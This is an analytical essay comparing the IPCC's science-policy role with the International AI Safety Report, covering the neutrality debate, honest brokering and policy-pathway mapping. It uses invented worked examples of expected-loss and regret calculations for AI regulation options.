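The IPCC has had more than three decades to influence governments, and researchers still disagree about how far it has succeeded. Rolf Lidskog and Göran Sundqvist review the dispute in a chapter of *Part V* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022), the section on influence in a book about the IPCC.

Shardul Agrawala argued in 1998 that the IPCC had kept societies interested in climate change and affected what governments agreed. He thought neither the UN climate convention nor the Kyoto Protocol would have been possible without it. As indirect evidence, he noted that the fossil fuel industry had funded many groups to look for weaknesses in the IPCC's reports, which would have been a waste of money if the reports had no effect.

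The International AI Safety Report does not seem to have attracted such a campaign. The AI industry may not think the Report worth attacking, or the Report's neutrality may have worked as intended by giving opponents little to attack.

Other researchers doubt Agrawala's conclusion. Reiner Grundmann pointed out that so many things influence climate policy that it is hard to tell causes from effects. Kari De Pryck argued that the IPCC's influence is more often claimed than shown, and that belief in it is part of the organisation's image of itself. The usual story matches each assessment with a political result:

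| IPCC assessment | Result often credited to it |
|---|---|
| First, 1990 | The UN climate convention, 1992 |
| Second, 1995 | The Kyoto Protocol |
| Third, 2001 | More attention to adapting to climate change |
| Fourth, 2007 | The target of limiting warming to 2°C |
| Fifth, 2013–14 | The Paris Agreement, 2015 |

Lidskog and Sundqvist consider this far too simple, because it assumes that knowledge comes first and policy follows. With the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, the policy came first. Governments agreed in Paris to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C, and then asked the IPCC how the world could do it and what difference it would make. Few studies existed at the time, so the political decision led scientists to produce much of the evidence.

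The request also shows an advantage that the IPCC has over the AI report. Governments that belong to the climate convention meet regularly, ask the IPCC for particular information and can use it in their negotiations. No comparable body has to consider the International AI Safety Report, which depends on summits whose hosts decide how much prominence to give it. So even if Agrawala was right about the IPCC, neutrality alone would probably not bring the AI report the same success.

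Some of the IPCC's own contributors think that neutrality has become a problem. David Victor, who helped lead the writing of a chapter for the fifth assessment, complained that seeking consensus and avoiding controversial topics had made the IPCC largely irrelevant to climate policy. Lidskog and Sundqvist agree that it needs to change. They think it should assess which measures are feasible and give advice, because under the Paris Agreement countries set their own targets and have to find ways of meeting them. Carraro and colleagues wanted the IPCC to get better at evaluating policy options. Lidskog and Sundqvist admit that this could cause controversy, because few governments would like having an international panel evaluate their policies.

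Their criticism suggests that the value of neutrality depends on whether a government already accepts that AI poses serious risks. A government that doubts this may listen to a report only if it trusts the process, so legitimacy matters most. Once a government accepts the risks and has to choose between safeguards, it needs relevant detail more than reassurance about the authors' motives. California had a working group to turn the evidence into principles, and the EU had a law that set out what its experts had to write. A small ministry with neither has to work out for itself how to apply the evidence.

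## Could scientists set out policy options without choosing among them?

Near the end of the Delhi discussion in February 2026, Bengio called the rule against recommendations a "great mandate" but thought a step was missing between the science and the political decision. He suggested that scientists could work with economists and social scientists to set out the reasonable options and the consequences they expect from each. "You could do this, you could do nothing," he said, according to Digital Watch's transcript. He accepted that policymaking is hard because values, objectives and interests conflict, and he did not want scientists to settle those conflicts.

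Josephine Teo had just given the panel an example of where such a list would help. She said almost every policymaker she meets is upset about harmful images that people make with AI. She asked whether watermarking was the right response, whether some other label would work better, and whether labelling was the right direction at all. She could learn from a review of the research how often watermarks survive editing, but the review would answer her question only if it also compared watermarks with the alternatives, including Singapore's law on removing such images.

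### The honest broker

Bengio's proposal resembles a role that the American political scientist Roger Pielke described in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*. Pielke distinguished several ways for scientists to deal with politics. A science arbiter only answers decision-makers' factual questions. An issue advocate tries to narrow their options, usually to one policy. An honest broker tries to widen the range of options, or at least to make clear what each one involves.

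Bengio has taken more than one of these roles. As chair of the Report, he is mostly an arbiter. He was an advocate before the Security Council and in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which called for new governance measures. In Delhi, he asked for honest brokers.

Pielke thinks an arbiter is enough when people share a goal. If a tornado is heading for a building, everyone inside wants to survive, so a forecast is more or less all they need to decide to go down to the basement. Research cannot settle a dispute about abortion like this, because the two sides want different things. Disputes about AI share features of both cases. No minister wants terrorists to get help with a virus, but ministers disagree about how much innovation they would give up to make that less likely. A list of options could show each minister what she would be giving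 up, but it would not end that disagreement.

Pielke also warned about "stealth issue advocates", who argue for a policy while appearing only to report the science. They can do this unintentionally, by leaving their value judgements unstated. A list of options gives them a new way to advocate, since they can make their preferred policy look good by listing it beside two bad ones. But readers can at least see the alternatives and ask what is missing.

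### Mapping policy pathways

Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of policy paths*, worked out how a large scientific assessment might act as an honest broker. They reject the idea that scientists should choose both the goals of policy and the means. They also reject a division of labour that many people find more natural, in which politicians choose the goals and scientists then find the best means. Their objection, which draws on the philosopher John Dewey, runs roughly as follows:

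1. Any means of reaching a goal has side effects on other things people care about.
2. Whether a goal is worth pursuing depends partly on those side effects.
3. People who learn about the side effects may therefore reasonably change the goal.
4. So scientists who treat the goal as fixed, and report only how to reach it, leave out something politicians need in order to judge the goal itself.

Their example is a government that wants to limit warming to 2°C at the lowest cost. It taxes carbon and subsidises renewable energy, and the energy industry responds by burning a lot of plant material. Growing the plants takes land, which may push up food prices and even add to emissions. The government now has to consider food security, which was not among its original goals. It may decide that 2°C is too ambitious, or that it should accept a more expensive route.

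Similarly, a government might aim to prevent the release of any AI model whose safeguards users can remove, and then learn that this would rule out most open-weight models, which outside researchers find easiest to study. It might still think the goal worthwhile, but it would know that pursuing it meant losing some safety research.

Edenhofer and Kowarsch want scientists to be "mapmakers" who lay out several "policy pathways", each combining a goal, the means of reaching it and the likely consequences. People affected by the problem would help define it and point out consequences the scientists had missed. The public would then debate the finished map, and politicians, the "navigators", would decide. Afterwards, scientists would check what the chosen policy had done and correct the map for the next assessment.

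### An example with three options

The regulator in the earlier example was considering a single rule on outside testing. Suppose a government is instead comparing three policies for powerful new models. The figures below are invented and combine each policy's cost with the harm that would still occur, in the same arbitrary units.

| Option | Loss if safeguards hold | Loss if safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|
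| No new rule | 0 | 100 |
| Mandatory outside testing | 10 | 40 |
| Delayed release | 30 | 35 |

Testing costs 10 and delay costs 30, whether or not a failure occurs. Testing cuts the harm of a failure from 100 to 30. Delay cuts it from 100 to 5, perhaps because it gives hospitals and banks time to prepare.

Let *p* be the probability that the safeguards fail. The expected losses are 100*p* with no new rule, 10 + 30*p* with testing and 30 + 5*p* with delay. Testing becomes better than no rule when

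100*p* > 10 + 30*p*, which gives *p* > 1/7, or about 14%.

Delay becomes better than testing when

10 + 30*p* > 30 + 5*p*, which gives *p* > 0.8.

A government that wants the smallest expected loss should therefore make no rule if it puts the probability of failure below 14%, require testing between 14% and 80%, and delay releases above 80%.

Some governments will have no idea what *p* is, but they can still choose without it. One way is to compare the options by regret, which is how much worse an option turns out than the best option would have been. If the safeguards fail, for instance, the best option was delay, with a loss of 35, so a government that made no rule has a regret of 65.

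| Option | Regret if safeguards hold | Regret if safeguards fail | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 0 | 65 | 65 |
| Mandatory outside testing | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Delayed release | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Testing has the smallest maximum regret. But a government could instead choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss. That option is delay, with a maximum loss of 35, compared with 40 for testing. Delay seems a poor choice, since the government would lose 5 less than with testing if the safeguards failed but 20 more if they held. Still, no scientific finding shows that choosing delay is mistaken.

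### What could a neutral report print?

A neutral report could present the three options, the evidence on what each would cost and prevent, and whatever is known about *p*. It could also include the thresholds of 14% and 80%, which follow from the other figures by arithmetic, and even the regrets. But it could not recommend that governments require testing on the grounds that testing has the smallest maximum regret, because that would mean deciding for readers how to act when the odds are unknown.

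The table also contains a value judgement. The loss of 40 is the sum of 10 units of cost, which fall mostly on companies and their customers, and 30 units of harm, which may fall on people who never used the product. Adding them treats a unit of cost as equal to a unit of harm. Governments that weigh cost and harm differently get different thresholds from the same evidence.

| Weight on harm, relative to cost | No rule is best | Testing is best | Delay is best |
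|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Below 29% | Above 29% | Never |
| Equal | Below 14% | From 14% to 80% | Above 80% |
| Double | Below 7% | From 7% to 40% | Above 40% |

The option with the smallest maximum regret also depends on how heavily a government weighs harm against cost. If it counts harm more than twice as heavily, that option is delay rather than testing. The writers should therefore give costs and harms separately, and preferably show who would bear them. Edenhofer and Kowarsch also want assessments to identify who would gain and who would lose from each option.

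Setting out policy options without choosing among them takes discipline. Ariadne, a German research project on the energy transition, developed a way of assessing combinations of climate policies and tried it on the car industry. One approach would support the market for electric cars and bring in extra tax revenue, and Ariadne's account of the work calls it "the most promising path toward climate neutrality". That is easier to defend than a similar sentence about AI, because Germany has already made climate neutrality its goal. Even so, a driver who cannot afford a new car might rank the paths differently.

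A table of options that left readers to supply the weights and the probability would be allowed under the 2026 wording of the Report's mandate, which excludes only "specific policy recommendations". The interim edition's stricter rule might have excluded such a table.

### The IPCC's experience with options

Edenhofer and Kowarsch think the IPCC's third working group, which deals with ways of cutting emissions, has partly followed their approach. A special report in 2011 set out rival views of the future of bioenergy and explored some practical consequences of each. The fifth assessment compared the implications of several levels of ambition without recommending one. Edenhofer co-chaired the working group at the time, so he was partly judging his own work, but he and Kowarsch also admit large gaps, including that researchers had done too little to find out what existing climate policies had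 achieved.

Almost a decade later, Pollitt and colleagues were much less satisfied. *The Role of the IPCC in Assessing Actionable Evidence for Climate Policymaking* says the IPCC's reports offer "scarce analytics on climate policy design", even though the reports contain the largest analytical exercise in the field. According to a summary by an institute that one of the authors founded, the third working group gets little press coverage and officials rarely use its reports in policy documents. When policymakers do turn to the IPCC, they usually want to justify taking action, not to decide which action to take.

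The working group has examined a great many scenarios, but a scenario in which coal use falls by a certain date is different from a policy that would make it fall. A minister still has to choose between a tax, a ban and a subsidy, and the carbon-price models that Pollitt and colleagues object to mostly leave out that choice. *Blurred boundaries at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, a 2025 article, makes the related criticism that the sixth assessment's annex on scenarios does not "state the exact policy assumptions" behind them. Without those assumptions, readers cannot tell which policy the results are about.

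Pollitt and colleagues want the IPCC to use a wider range of models and to update its advice more often than twice a decade. They illustrate the point with a modelling framework that some of them helped develop, so they have a stake in what they recommend. They concede that it would not solve every problem they raise.

Better evidence about policies does exist. INET Oxford, an economics research institute, describes a study that examined 1,500 climate measures, using a statistical method to detect sudden falls in emissions after governments intervened. The study found 63 successes. *Policy mixes outperform standalone measures in advancing emissions reductions*, from 10 New Insights in Climate Science, reports that these cut emissions by an average of 19%. Bans on coal-fired power stations or petrol cars achieved little by themselves but worked when governments combined them with taxes or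 price incentives, as Britain did for coal and Norway for cars.

A neutral assessment could include all of this. It would help a minister who wanted to cut emissions decide whether a ban would be enough, and a minister with other priorities could ignore it. The study was possible because many countries have had climate policies for decades and emissions are fairly easy to measure. AI laws are new, and nobody keeps a comparable count of the harms they are meant to prevent.

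People who write for the IPCC do not seem eager to go much further. *Science for transformative change* (2024) reports interviews with 18 IPCC experts, who clearly distinguished policy-relevant from policy-prescriptive work and thought it important to avoid the latter. About 60 people were invited, so those who agreed may not be typical. The study also notes that governments increasingly want assessments to cover solutions, which will make it harder to avoid prescribing policy.

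### Two proposals for AI

Lee Tiedrich, who moderated the Delhi discussion and advised on the Report, has since helped present a different way of getting from evidence to policy. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) introduces a short guide that three researchers wrote with support from Mila. The article appeared on the OECD's AI policy website on 4 December 2026.

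The guide starts from the premise that managing risk usually requires estimating how likely an event is and how bad it would be. Many AI risks have no reliable estimate of either. For example, officials may know that AI can help with certain hacking tasks without knowing how much more often hackers will attack or how much damage they will do. The guide therefore suggests that governments focus less on prediction and more on resilience. They could reduce society's vulnerabilities, limit how far harm spreads, and preserve their ability to adapt as they learn more.

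This is sensible, and it would help a government that could not estimate *p*. If, in the invented example, a programme of backup systems costs 5 and halves the harm from any failure, the worst result with no new rule falls from 100 to 55. A government that has badly misjudged the probability would then lose much less.

But investing in resilience also changes the case for the other options. With the programme in place, testing reduces expected loss only if the probability of failure is above 2/7 (about 29%), twice the old threshold, and delay is never the best choice. A company that opposed compulsory testing could reasonably quote these results, and a critic could reply that taxpayers were now paying for backups so that the company could release its models sooner. Advice to favour resilience is therefore milder than a recommendation to pass a particular law, but it is not neutral in the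 way a list of options could be.

Rishi Bommasani, who worked on both the California report and the 2026 edition, argued in October 2025 that there are ways to produce and summarise evidence about AI, but none to establish what scientists agree on (Bommasani, 2025, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*). He considers the Report the best summary available and thinks it should remain a summary, because producing it already takes more than a hundred people many months. He wants the task of forming a consensus to go to NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024.

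He takes the IPCC as his model. Its authors seek agreement through discussion rather than voting, use standard terms for degrees of uncertainty, and may describe alternative interpretations where they cannot agree. He does not expect AI researchers to agree about everything, but he hopes that where they do agree, governments can prioritize measures that are technically feasible and supported by research.

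A consensus of this kind would shorten a list of options, and whether that is neutral depends on why an option is removed. If researchers agreed that "unlearning" could not make open-weight models safe, they could remove it as a safeguard on factual grounds. But agreeing that governments should make companies pay for outside audits would be advocacy, however many researchers agreed.

Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on the AI industry for money and that many of its participants and leaders work there. He believes the conference can handle these ties much as it handles conflicts of interest in peer review. That seems optimistic, because an organiser can replace a reviewer who has a conflict, but excluding everyone with a stake in AI regulation would remove many of the best-informed people. AI researchers also have no special knowledge of what a testing rule would cost or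 how courts would apply it. Bengio's version, which includes economists and social scientists, is better suited to those questions.

### Who chooses the list?

Edenhofer and Kowarsch quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's remark that "definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". In the invented example, the writers could exercise this power by leaving out mandatory testing and printing only the other two options.

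| Government's estimate of *p* | Loss with no rule | Loss with delay | Loss with testing (left out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 31 | 16 |
| 50% | 50 | 32.5 | 25 |

The shorter table leaves out testing, so the government that puts the risk at 20% makes no rule, and the one that puts it at 50% delays releases. Both would have preferred testing if they had known about it. Yet every figure in the table is correct, and it contains no recommendation.

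No table could include every policy option. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* database lists more than 2,200 measures from 47 published frameworks. Many of these measures presumably overlap, but governments can also combine them, and 2,200 measures make about 2.4 million possible pairs. If AI policy is anything like climate policy, combining measures matters a good deal.

The IPCC's record suggests that the choice of options will reflect who makes it. *Past peak prominence* (Gusheva, Pfenninger and Lilliestam, 2024) examined the research behind the third working group's reports and found that one field, which builds large computer models of the economy and the climate, had disproportionate influence on the Summary for Policymakers. A small number of men in Western Europe and the United States dominate that field, so the IPCC may have missed solutions that other people would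 have suggested. The field's influence declined in the sixth assessment, however. *Threshold, budget and deadline* (2021) argues that IPCC pathways shape politics even without recommendations.

Edenhofer and Kowarsch accept that bias is a danger here. They want policymakers and other interested people to help choose the pathways, and they want some of the pathways to reflect opposing political views. For the AI report, this could mean announcing a rule before writing begins, such as listing every type of measure that at least one nominating government has adopted or formally proposed, along with the option of doing nothing. The chair would then have less influence over the list. Such a rule would miss ideas that none of these governments has adopted or proposed, so the scientists should be able to add a few of their own and explain why.

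Schattschneider's remark applies just as much when scientists do not set out the options. A minister still chooses from some list, which her officials, party and lobbyists will then draw up. A published list with reasons for each inclusion would at least be easier to criticise than a private briefing.

### What if the estimates are poor?

The figures in the example were invented, and for most AI policies there is little evidence to replace them with. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, describe the effectiveness of the available measures as underexplored. They asked 76 experts to judge how effective various measures would be. Those judgments are useful, but a measure that experts rate highly may still prevent little harm.

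The consequences of a law also depend on how companies, voters and other governments respond to it. Even climate researchers, who have been building scenarios for decades, have trouble accounting for such responses. In *Climate futures require politics*, Leininger, Buhaug and colleagues point out that the standard set of social and economic scenarios still does not represent political development quantitatively. An estimate of the effects of compulsory testing in Britain would have to include how foreign companies would react, which is what worries the business secretary.

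Poor estimates can still be useful if the writers give them as ranges. Suppose nobody knows how much harm would get past outside testers after a failure, and the writers can say only that it is somewhere between 10 and 60, instead of exactly 30. The options then compare as follows:

| Government's estimate of *p* | No rule | Testing | Delay | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 10.5 to 13 | 30.25 | No rule |
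| 30% | 30 | 13 to 28 | 31.5 | Testing |
| 60% | 60 | 16 to 46 | 33 | Testing or delay |

The uncertainty about the testers doesn't change the choice of governments that put the risk at 5% or 30%. But the choice of the government that puts it at 60% depends on how good the testers are, so it has a reason to find out before committing. Given only a single estimate of 30, that government would have thought testing was clearly better and missed this dependence.

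Ranges do not help if they are so wide that every option could be the best at any plausible probability. In that case the writers should leave the cell empty and explain what research would fill it. An AI policy table that followed this rule would probably have many empty cells at first. The writers would be under pressure to fill them, because empty cells look like a failure and a weak guess in a table looks much like a good estimate. Readers might also think an empty cell means that a policy has no effect.

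### Would governments put up with it?

Edenhofer and Kowarsch, like Lidskog and Sundqvist, expect governments to resist. They add that some politicians and researchers are so sure of the right policy that they do not want to see it compared with others. They still think the effort is worthwhile, because at least some of the people involved are willing to learn.

The International AI Safety Report may be less able than the IPCC to withstand resistance from governments. If governments stay involved because the report is neutral, a table that evaluates their policies could drive some of them away even if it contains no recommendations. For example, if a table showed that compulsory testing prevented more harm at a modest cost, opposition politicians in Britain would quote it in Parliament, and it would hardly matter to ministers that the report had not recommended the policy.

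On the other hand, the United States withdrew its support from an edition with no such table. It is also unclear how ministers in general would react to one. Pedersen, Gomes and colleagues note in *Science-policy* that researchers have seldom studied what policymakers think of climate scenarios. They surveyed the officials who act as national contacts for the UN climate convention, and 57 of the 278 responded. Apparently no one has asked the people who might use a table of options for AI.

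Publishing the options separately would reduce the risk. The Report could continue as it is, while a different group wrote short papers on particular decisions for the governments that wanted them. A government that disliked a paper could then reject it without giving up the Report. Something like this already happens informally, since two people who worked on the Report also helped write the Carnegie Endowment's paper on California's choices.

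Publishing policy options separately from the Report would create problems. Governments that had not asked for a paper would have little reason to trust it, and if Bengio or other prominent contributors wrote it, many readers would attribute it to the Report anyway. A government that commissioned a paper might ask only about policies it already favoured, so the writers would need the right to add alternatives. They should always include the option of doing nothing.

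Teo's question about harmful images would be a good subject for a first paper. Politicians in most countries agree that they want fewer such images, and the harm is already happening, so the writers would not have to estimate how likely an unprecedented harm is. Singapore's law could also provide some evidence of how a policy worked in practice, which is missing for most AI policies. Researchers could compare how long harmful images stayed online before and after the law took effect, and do the same in a country that had chosen watermarks instead.
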